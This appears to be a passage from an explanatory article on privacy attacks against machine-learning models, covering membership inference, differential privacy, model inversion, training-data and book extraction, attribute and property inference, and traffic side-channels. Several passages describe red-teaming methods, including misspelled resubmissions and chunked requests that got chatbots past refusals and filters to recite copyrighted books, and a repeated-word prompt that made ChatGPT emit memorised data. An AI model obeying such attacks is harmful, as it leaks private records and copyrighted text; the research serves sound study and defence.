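| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2, 1 billion | Matched pairs and a coin flip | AUC 0.57 from the model alone, 0.77 with an ideal comparison model |

The last two rows are from October 2026 and use OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks. The compression attack, one of the oldest and simplest, tied for best. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text and account for much of what success the attacks had.

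*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on how predictable they were, which Shi and colleagues had not done. With this matching, the scores of attacks that use only the target model fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. These attacks seem to mostly measure how easy a text is to predict. This probably explains a good part of the gap between the two results, though the two tests also used different kinds of text.

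### One document or a whole collection

Banaei and colleagues could go further because they controlled a training run, which no real attacker does. They repeated an official 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced some of the documents with their own. They prepared 7,814 matched pairs of documents and chose at random which one of each pair to include. They then compared the resulting model with the institute's released model, which had not been trained on the inserted documents.

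In 4,832 pairs of new documents, the document included once in training gained more in likelihood than its partner 85.4% of the time. But the gains varied so much between documents that a test based on them identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Adjusting for each document's measurement noise raised this to 8.8%. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, 0.8% of the documents flagged by the unadjusted test would be members.

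Some documents are far easier to identify than these averages suggest. With a separate cut-off for each type of text, the attack found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition again made a large difference. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 6% of papers the model had seen once, 14% of those seen twice, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each rests on only about 100 pairs.

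A whole collection is much easier to detect than one document. In the main group, the average difference within a pair was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of those differences. Averaging over 13 pairs divides the random variation by √13, which puts the average roughly 2.6 standard errors above zero, enough to detect the collection 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An attacker who trained a comparison model from the same recipe, with the data in another order, would need 14 pairs. One who used only the publicly released model from before this training stage would need 87.

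All these tests need matched documents that the model did not train on. Without them, a test can produce a convincing false result. Banaei and colleagues held some scientific papers out of training, but the model still assigned them a higher probability after training on similar papers. This effect was almost twice as large as the effect of including a particular paper. Testing a larger collection doesn't help, because the probability of every document in it shifts in the same way.

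### When membership matters

For most text on the public web, being in a training set reveals nothing private. Revealing membership is harmful when the training set was selected for something sensitive. In the case of the clinic for one rare disease, knowing that a patient's record was in the training set amounts to knowing their diagnosis. An attacker can learn this using a record that doesn't mention the disease, such as one from an unrelated hospital visit, if it overlaps enough with the record used in training.

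The attacker also has some practical advantages in these cases. A clinic's dataset is small, the developer may train on it many times, and the attacker may have good reason to suspect that a particular person's record is in it. Near-chance results on language models trained once on trillions of tokens are therefore weak evidence that a clinic's model is safe.

The same test also has legitimate uses. Developers can use it to check whether a model leaks, whether it still shows traces of data they tried to remove, or whether exam questions got into the training data and inflated its test scores. Authors and publishers can use it to investigate whether a developer trained on their work without permission.

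A test that finds 4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate is little help to the author of one novel, because a false accusation in a copyright claim has serious consequences. A publisher with hundreds of titles is better placed because it can test them together. It would still need comparable books that the developer definitely didn't use, and the closest match might be unpublished manuscripts by the same authors. It would also need token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Even a convincing result would show only that the developer used the books, not that this use was illegal.

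*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) suggests checking this kind of audit by repeating it on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. If the audit also appears to succeed there, it is picking up differences between the datasets, and only accuracy beyond that level counts as evidence that the target model trained on the data in question.

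### Differential privacy

Attack results can show that a model leaks, but they can't show that it will withstand a better attack next year. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that covers every possible attack. It is a property of the training procedure, not of a particular model, and the procedure must include some randomness. Take any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set Y of models that training might produce. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

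Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y] + δ

A small ε means that swapping one patient's record for another barely changes the odds of any outcome. δ allows a small exception and is normally far below one divided by the number of records. Yeom and colleagues use the stricter version of differential privacy, in which δ = 0.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let Y be all the models that would lead the attacker to say "member" about a certain patient. If the patient's record is in the data, the probability of landing in Y is the true-positive rate. If another record is there in its place, it is the false-positive rate. So for every attack,

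TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 2.718 × 0.1% + 0.001%, or about 0.27%, of members. If 1 candidate in 1,000 is a member, at most about 0.3% of the records the attack flags will be members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the limit is nearly 300%, so it doesn't constrain the attack. A model trained with ε = 8 may still resist every known attack, but the differential privacy guarantee doesn't ensure this at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

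Yeom and colleagues also proved that the attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1, but for ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is not a useful limit because an advantage can't exceed 1. The limit on the true-positive rate is more informative when the attacker wants few false alarms.

The inequality can also be used in reverse, to test a claimed guarantee against an attack's results. LiRA identified 8.4% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 84. If δ and sampling error are ignored, the training procedure could not have had an ε below ln 84, or about 4.4.

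To get the guarantee for a neural network, developers usually cap how much any one record can influence each training step and then add random noise. Both measures make the model less accurate. The drop tends to be largest for unusual patients, because the guarantee limits the memorisation that predictions about them depend on. More training data helps, because the same amount of noise matters less when averaged over more records. The drop in accuracy can also be small for simple models. Yeom and colleagues cite a private training method that gives near-optimal results for a class of models with well-behaved loss functions.

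The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to published results of the 2020 census. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it had trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that limits any attack to identifying about 0.74% of members. Google said the model performed roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, which would be a large sacrifice in performance for a commercial chatbot. The guarantee also applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If a patient's story appeared in ten sequences, the limit on detecting all ten together would use e^20 instead of e^2, which is too loose to protect the patient.

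## Reconstructing training records from a model

An employer who runs a membership test must already have the employee's record. An attacker with no records may try to get them out of the model, and security writers often call any such attempt "inversion", though the word covers two different processes. In model inversion, the attacker searches for an input that fits the model's outputs, such as a picture that a face-recognition model labels with a certain name. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to output text or images that it memorised. Inversion produces a new picture or row of numbers that may not resemble any real record, while extraction can produce the record itself, word for word. To interpret a single figure for "model inversion", such as IBM's share of reported incidents, readers need to know which of the two it includes.

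### Inversion as a search

An attacker inverts the two-feature version of the hospital's classifier by searching for the patient profile with the highest score. Both features raise the score, so that profile is a patient who had a recent hospital stay and lives alone. The attacker learns the model's typical high-risk patient, but thousands of people fit that description, and possibly none of them was in the training data.

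With more features, the attacker can't try every combination and has to measure how the model's output changes with each feature, then adjust the features to increase it, as the clinic manager did. The manager wanted to change a particular patient's score, whereas an attacker who inverts a model wants to recover the input itself.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) credits Fredrikson and colleagues with introducing model inversion. Their best-known version, from 2015, targeted face recognition and used the model's confidence scores. The attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the model's labels, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an arbitrary image to raise the score for that name. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical result as a "fuzzy" image of a person the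 classifier can recognise.

### Why the result may be an average

A very simple face-recognition model might store only the average of each person's training photographs and give a new picture a higher score the closer it is to that average. If a person wears dark-framed glasses in two of three photographs, a pixel on the frame might have a brightness of 0.2 in those two and 0.8 in the third. The average, 0.4, gets the highest score, so inversion produces a half-visible frame that appears in none of the photographs.

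Neural networks learn the features that a person's photographs share rather than storing an average like this, and inversion tends to return those features. The harm depends on what the class represents. Even an averaged face may identify someone if each class is one person, whereas the average of a class such as "high-risk patients" doesn't match any one patient. The worst case is a class with only one training record, because the average is then that record.

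Attackers can also train a second network to turn a model's outputs back into inputs. In the usual procedure, described in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), the attacker feeds records into the target, collects the outputs, and trains the second network on the pairs, using squared error as the loss. This also produces averages. If a 40-year-old and an 80-year-old get identical outputs, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is 60, which is wrong for both. The paper's baseline assumes that the attacker has the target's training set, and therefore already has the records the attack is meant to reconstruct. The paper's own method uses images and texts from generative models instead.

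### What image generators changed

Most possible combinations of pixels look like static, and some static gets a high score. A search without limits can therefore end in a picture that the model labels confidently and no person would recognise. In 2020, researchers began to restrict the search with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs of other people, then searches over its input numbers instead of over pixels. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) gives the general form of the leading attacks:

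w* = the w that minimises −log P(y | G(w)) + λ × L(w)

Here w is the list of numbers, G(w) is the face the generator produces from it, and P(y | G(w)) is the target's confidence that the face belongs to person y. The first term is small when this confidence is high. The second, L(w), penalises implausible faces, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Reconstructed faces now look like photographs, but they may not be accurate. The generator learned from other people's faces and fills in any details that the target model's scores don't determine, so a reconstruction might have the right jaw but the wrong eyes.

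Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target, identifies the reconstruction as the intended person. The title of *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* calls such standards misleading. Evasion works because classifiers can be confident about inputs that look wrong to a person, so the second classifier's agreement is weak evidence that the reconstruction resembles the intended person.

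Most of these attacks need white-box access, but a 2022 method needs only the model's labels. It uses changes in the label to estimate which way to move, and steers towards the middle of the class. Hiding scores therefore makes inversion harder but not impossible. Other defences change how the model is trained. For example, a developer can take a model trained on public data, keep its early layers fixed, and adjust only the later ones on private data.

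### Extracting text from a language model

A language model already outputs the kind of thing it was built from, so an attacker doesn't have to search for an input that resembles a record. The difficulty is finding the memorised passages among everything else the model writes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues worked out a procedure on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters:

1. Generate a large amount of text. They produced three sets of 200,000 samples, each 256 tokens long. For one set they gave the model no opening text, for another they made its early word choices more random, and for the third they supplied 5 to 10 tokens from web pages.
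2. Rank the samples by how likely the model finds them. The basic measure is perplexity, exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. At 0.9 it is about 1.1.
3. Verify the most promising samples. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then checked the samples against the training data.

Ranking applies a membership test to text that the model has generated. Perplexity alone worked badly, because repeated phrases are also easy to predict. Among samples generated without opening text, only 9 of the 100 candidates chosen by perplexity were memorised. Dividing the perplexity score by the text's compressed size, as one of the membership tests on language models does, raised that to 59. The same method found 67 when the samples began with text from the web.

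Across all methods, 604 of 1,800 candidates were memorised. Most were things like news items, licences and log files, but 46 contained names of individuals outside the news and 16 gave private people's contact details. GPT-2 had barely overfitted, with a training loss only about 10% below its loss on new text. Membership tests on such models do poorly for typical passages, but an attacker extracting text can keep only the candidates with the most extreme scores.

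Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked why attacks like this had recovered so little, roughly 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. When researchers prompted models with the actual openings of training passages, the models could complete about 1% of their training data. Most of the gap arose because researchers checked outputs by hand, which was so slow that they missed most of the training data the models were already producing.

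Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and checked the output against a searchable index they had built of the training data. They counted any exact match of at least 50 tokens as memorised, and found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised sequences per model.

ChatGPT at first seemed much safer. Its developers had trained it to converse rather than continue a text, so only 0.02% of its output was identified as memorised. But when the researchers asked it to repeat one word forever, it eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it memorised. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9% of the outputs they checked for it. They told OpenAI on August 30, 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Other people had noticed the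 odd behaviour that summer without realising that some of the text was training data.

### Books from open-weight models

A 50-token match proves that a model memorised a sentence or two, but copyright lawsuits have led researchers to ask how much of a particular book a model has memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books.

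Because they had the parameters, they could give the model 50 tokens from a book and calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, instead of generating text and checking for a match. This probability is the product of the probabilities of those 50 tokens. Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% probability, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%, then moved 10 characters further into the book and repeated the calculation.

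The table shows how much of two novels lay within passages that an attacker could extract with at least a given probability. At 50%, the attacker would need two tries on average to extract a passage.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, first *Harry Potter* book | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B, first *Harry Potter* book | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
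| Pythia 12B, first *Harry Potter* book | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Researchers extracted a near-perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B using only the book's first few words. The model had also memorised essentially all of Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, the pirated collection that contains all these books. A low average can therefore hide the full memorisation of individual books, which matters to their authors. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, so the results don't show that models generally copy the books they are trained on.

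The researchers checked for false alarms by running the same test on books published after the training data was collected. No passage came close to the cut-off except copyright notices and popular quotations.

### Books from production models

Commercial chatbots don't reveal these probabilities, and they have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots, all since superseded, in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. If the model complied, they kept asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied immediately. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to resubmit the instruction with random misspellings and other changes until one version got past the refusal.

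They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the book's order. These are the results for the first *Harry Potter* book:

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
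| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and warn against using the results to rank them. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, but most attempts still recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude reproduced nearly all of four books, two of which are still in copyright. They recovered none of a novel from July 2025, which was too recent for any of the models to have seen.

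The researchers notified all four companies on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its chat application, though the researchers don't say their finding was the reason. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

A model that can print most of a novel from its first sentence must hold the text in some form. In 2023, OpenAI and Google both told the US Copyright Office that their models contain no copies of training data. OpenAI argued that a model consists of numbers, but so does any digital file. Whether the law should treat the model as a copy is a separate question.

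### How long a match has to be

A model can reproduce a phrase without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B. The model correctly produced the last 10 tokens of 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. It did so about 24% as often for comparable passages outside the training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to the text being predictable.

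One proposed test scores the passage in question alongside N passages that the model can't have seen. If k of those score at least as high, the chance of a false alarm is (k + 1)/(N + 1). With 999 comparison passages, four of which score at least as high, the chance is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The test depends on finding comparison passages that are similar enough to the passage in question, and difficulty in doing this spoiled many membership tests on language models.

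The test can also detect passages that nobody could extract in practice. For some books, a 50-token passage counts as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B if its probability exceeds 10⁻²⁷. An attacker could sample for a lifetime without seeing a passage near that threshold. The researchers therefore want to call a passage "extractable" only if it passes the test and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries.

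Match length is central to a dispute over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of over 460 words. They also report that fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

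The 85–90% figure counts any match of five or more words, pooled over 100 attempts at every excerpt. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that researchers normally require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper also objects that a detailed summary in the prompt supplies many of the words counted as recalled. Liu and colleagues removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can rebuild a sentence from names and events without copying five words in a row. Cooper, who worked on both book studies above, estimates that the GPT-4o runs alone cost about $11,500, or around $140 a book.

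The criticism of the headline number is right. In Liu and colleagues' own breakdown of the tests on other authors, matches of five to nine words account for 76.6% of the text counted as recovered, and passages of 50 words or more for only 5.6%. But for some books, recovery remains high even when only long passages are counted. On GPT-4o, passages of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of *Coraline*. Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more memorised text.

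### What raises memorisation

Nasr and colleagues cite several studies in which models were much more likely to output a passage that appeared many times in the training data. Because of this, a model's ability to complete parts of a book can wrongly suggest that it was trained on the whole book. Microsoft's Phi 4 could complete four short stretches of one copyrighted book, although its developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books. The stretches included passages from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech, which probably appeared on many web pages in the training data.

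Larger models generally memorise more. In a billion tokens of output, Nasr and colleagues found about 628,000 different memorised sequences from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 2.9 million from the 65-billion-parameter model. The pattern doesn't hold for every book. Pythia 12B had memorised a slightly larger share of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level than Llama 3.1 70B, although both shares were tiny.

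Longer training also seems to increase leakage, and companies often train smaller models for longer so that they can use them in place of larger ones that cost more to run. Much of the memorising can happen early in training, as *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

Prompt length affects how much memorised text an attacker can extract, but it doesn't change how much the model has memorised. In their tests on books, Cooper and colleagues prompted models with opening passages of 25 to 800 tokens. Longer passages revealed more, but the gains tapered off, and Llama 3.1 70B never completed some long stretches of books that it had otherwise largely memorised. An attacker who wants a stranger's medical record won't have 800 tokens of it, so tests with long prompts show more leakage than that attacker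 would get.

### Deduplication and output filters

Removing repeated text before training (deduplication) should reduce memorisation if repetition causes it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recommend deduplication but warn that it can't stop every attack. GPT-2's developers had already removed duplicate documents, and the model still leaked training text.

Nasr and colleagues' results include two sizes of Pythia model, each trained both with and without deduplication. The deduplicated versions leaked slightly more.

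| Pythia model | Memorised share of output | Different memorised sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| 1.4 billion, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| 6.9 billion, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

Deduplication may still be useful despite this. Removing duplicate documents doesn't remove a licence or famous quotation that appears in many different documents. A developer who then trains on as many tokens as before also repeats the remaining text more often. A model can still memorise an unusual record that appears only once.

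Output filters block memorised text before the user sees it. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, Gemini's filter sometimes returned an empty reply with a link about reciting copyrighted material. This happened less often when the researchers changed the settings and reworded the request. Claude stopped refusing when they asked for 250 tokens at a time instead of 1,000. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter, but sometimes complied with the same request later. The researchers extracted more text from it by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying.

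Filters make extraction slower and more expensive, and they probably prevent most accidental recitation. A company can compare replies with a list of published books, but to filter patient records the same way, it would have to keep a copy or fingerprint of every record. A filter that looks for exact matches will also miss a passage with a few words changed.

Memorised text stays in the model even when training or a filter keeps it out of the output. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published both before and after training it to follow instructions. The earlier version readily reproduced books and the later one hardly did, but after fine-tuning on Murakami's writing, the later version reproduced most of the text again. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also run it without the developer's filter.

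### Leaks from connected documents

Suppose the hospital launches a chatbot that can look up patients' files. When a visitor asks a question, the software finds a file that seems relevant and adds its text to the model's prompt. If the software doesn't check who is asking, the chatbot may print another patient's diagnosis. The model has copied that diagnosis from the prompt, not memorised it.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish information in a model's training data from information the model has access to, and they index attacks on training data separately from compromises of connected resources. Incident descriptions often don't make this distinction. "Chatbot exposes patient records" could describe either kind of leak, or records the model made up. Nasr and colleagues checked ChatGPT outputs that contained apparent personal details and could confirm the details in 85.8% of them.

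Investigators can often find out whether a chatbot leaked information from its model's training data or from files it can access. If the leaked file is newer than the training data, the model can't have memorised it. Investigators can also disconnect the files and repeat the query, or add a record for an invented patient to the files and see whether the chatbot ever mentions that person.

The repair depends on whether the record came from a connected document or from the model's training data. The hospital can fix a leak from a connected document the same day by correcting the permissions or removing the file, but a memorised record may require a filter or a newly trained model. Deduplication and differential privacy during training do not protect files that the software later adds to the prompt. Connected files may also be the more serious exposure, because they are current and complete,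 while memorised text is often partial and out of date.

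## Inferring personal attributes, dataset properties and users' prompts

An attacker who already has most of a patient's record can use a model to work out the missing entry, which is called attribute inference. A deployed system can also reveal a fact about its whole training set, or what another customer has just typed into it.

### Predicting a gene from a drug dose

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, yet the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. The dose depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so the model uses the patient's genetic variants along with details such as age, height and weight. The researchers trained it on data from 2,644 patients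 in an international collection.

The attacker knows a patient's real dose and some background details, and wants to know the patient's genes. The gene VKORC1 comes in three combinations, so the attacker enters the patient's details three times, once with each. Suppose the model predicts 41, 33 and 25 milligrams a week, and the patient takes 25. If the three combinations are equally common and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 milligrams, the probabilities of the three combinations are about 2%, 29% and 69%, so the attacker picks the third. If some combinations are more common, the attacker also weights each one by its frequency.

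The attack identified the combination of VKORC1 correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common combination. A model trained specifically to predict the gene was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing the most common combination, which was right 75% of the time.

Fredrikson and colleagues called their method model inversion, a name researchers also use for reconstructing faces. *Robust Privacy* (2026) classifies the method as attribute inference because it recovers only some of a person's attributes.

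### Leakage or ordinary prediction

Part of this success does not depend on whose records trained the model. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) made the general objection in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, during a dispute over the US census. Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. The researchers did not violate his privacy, since they made the discovery before he was born. Bun and colleagues write that to conclude otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

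VKORC1 affects the warfarin dose in everyone, including people outside the training set. Running the same attack on those people helps show how much the model leaks about its own patients. Fredrikson and colleagues did this with 853 other patients, and the attack was only 3 points less accurate on VKORC1. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, argue that accuracy on people outside the training set is the right baseline. Using it cuts the attack's gain from 22 points to 3, and they conclude that the original paper misjudged the privacy risk.

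They illustrate the problem with an attacker who predicts the sex of construction workers and is right 98% of the time. Anyone could do as well by always guessing "male", so this looks like a serious leak only when compared with a coin flip.

The 3-point gap persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues split the patients differently 100 times, so the model seems to leak a little about the people it was trained on. The other 19 points are a risk to anyone whose dose the attacker knows, including patients who refuse to contribute a record.

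Whether access to the model helps an attacker depends on what data the attacker already has. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared these attacks with imputation, the standard statistical practice of filling in a missing value from patterns in other people's records. In one test, the attacker tried to pick out Hispanic patients from Texas hospital records. The table shows how many of the attacker's 100 most confident picks were right.

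| Method | Attacker has 5,000 similar records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Black-box attack | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| White-box attack | 64 | 51 | 50 |

An attacker with 5,000 records hardly needs the model, but for one with only 50, white-box access doubles the number of correct picks. Black-box access helps less, and in Jayaraman and Evans's tests it rarely revealed anything an attacker could not learn without the model. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) finds that, for the most vulnerable groups, attacks on the model can do better than imputation from realistic outside data.

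An attack's raw accuracy is not enough to judge the risk of contributing a record or releasing a model. Someone deciding whether to contribute a record should compare the attack's success on members and non-members. An owner deciding whether to release a model should also consider what attackers could already predict without it.

Differential privacy isn't guaranteed to hide a general link between a gene and a dose, but Fredrikson and colleagues tested it against the attack. With ε at 1 or below, the attack no longer did better on patients in the training data than on others, and at ε = 1 it beat guessing on VKORC1 by only 5 points. But in simulated clinical trials, the noise in models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the usual fixed starting dose. Any method that hides the gene's effect from an attacker is also likely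 to make the model less useful for choosing doses.

### Guessing traits from someone's writing

Language models can infer personal attributes from text outside their training data. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 infers that the writer is from Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre.

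Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human profilers and took 1/240 of the time.

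"Right" here means that GPT-4 matched the labels the researchers had assigned by hand after reading the profiles. The researchers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, but they couldn't check their labels with the writers. They also chose forums likely to contain personal details and dropped labels they were unsure of, so accuracy is probably lower for an ordinary person's comments.

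After a commercial tool had deleted every place name it detected, GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%. Local slang and habits remained in the text.

Newer systems can identify people as well as infer their traits. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles from the forum Hacker News, and it identified users with high precision. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested models without internet access. Given a single text and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It also found the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Obscure writers were much harder to identify. Another model,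 Claude Opus 5.5, did not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by people it had rated as unknown to it.

Staab and colleagues' method is better described as using a model than as attacking one. GPT-4 infers Melbourne from a clue in the commuter's comment, as a well-read person could, only faster. The inference reveals nothing about the model's owner or its training records. The warfarin attacker, by contrast, targets a particular model because it was trained on patient data.

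Desai and colleagues' result is harder to classify. The reviews were private, but the model could identify who wrote them only because it had apparently learned their writing styles from their public work. An attacker who uses the model this way is drawing on information about people in the training data, so "inference attack" is a fairer description. A chatbot that steers its users into revealing personal details is a different case, because the attacker is the chatbot's operator. In simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues' chatbot guessed its users' location, age and sex correctly 59.2% of the time.

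The distinction affects which defences work. Adding noise when training the hospital's classifier and limiting queries to it don't stop someone from pasting a patient's forum posts into a chatbot. The chatbot's provider could train it to refuse, but Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from existing models, and having an AI rewrite a text before posting it only partly hides the author.

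### Estimating a fact about the training set

Property inference is used to learn facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of the hospital's 5,000 patients covered by a certain insurer. A rival hospital negotiating with that insurer might find the number useful, even though it identifies no patient.

The rival can estimate the share of patients with the insurer by training shadow models, as in membership inference, but varying the make-up of the training data instead of including or leaving out one record. Patients with the insurer make up 30% of the training set for half of the shadow models and 60% for the other half. The rival trains an attack model to distinguish the two groups by their scores on the same test patients, and also by their parameters if the rival has white-box access. The attack model then predicts which group the hospital's model resembles.

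In an invented example, the shadow models' scores for one test patient average 0.40 in the 30% group and 0.46 in the 60% group, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in both. If the hospital's model returns 0.46, that score is about three times as likely under 60% as under 30%. Four such scores would together be about 90 times as likely if they varied independently, but scores from a single model do not, so the real evidence would be weaker. The method also depends on the rival's records resembling the hospital's in other ways, because a difference in age, for example, could shift the scores just as much.

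*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) traces property inference to work by Ateniese and colleagues on older kinds of model. It also describes two ways to attack a language model fine-tuned on private data. One compares word frequencies with those from shadow models. The other has the model generate a lot of text and counts how often the property appears. To estimate the share of women among patients, an attacker could generate 1,000 medical conversations and have a second model label the sex of the patient in each. If 620 are about women, the estimate is 62%. The random error is about 1.5 percentage points, but the estimate could be much further off if the model doesn't reproduce the proportions in its training data.

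*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) warns that fine-tuning data in fields such as healthcare, finance and law often contains confidential facts of this kind. A manufacturer could be exposed in the same way if it fine-tuned a support chatbot on past complaints about its laptops. A competitor could get the chatbot to write typical complaints and might find that a third of them mention an overheating battery, which the manufacturer would rather keep quiet.

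Facts about a dataset can also help an attacker learn about individuals, as they did for the attacker with only 50 records in Jayaraman and Evans's test.

### Reading a conversation's topic from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper may be able to infer what a person is asking a chatbot from their encrypted traffic, without querying the chatbot. An internet provider, or anyone monitoring the Wi-Fi in a café, can see this traffic. Encryption hides the content of the messages but not their timing, and it usually adds only a constant to their size.

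Chatbots tend to send a reply piece by piece as they write it. If each message carries one token plus a fixed 100 bytes of other data, messages of 103, 108 and 105 bytes contain tokens of 3, 8 and 5 characters. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from sequences of token lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

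In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to detect a topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from message sizes and timing, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

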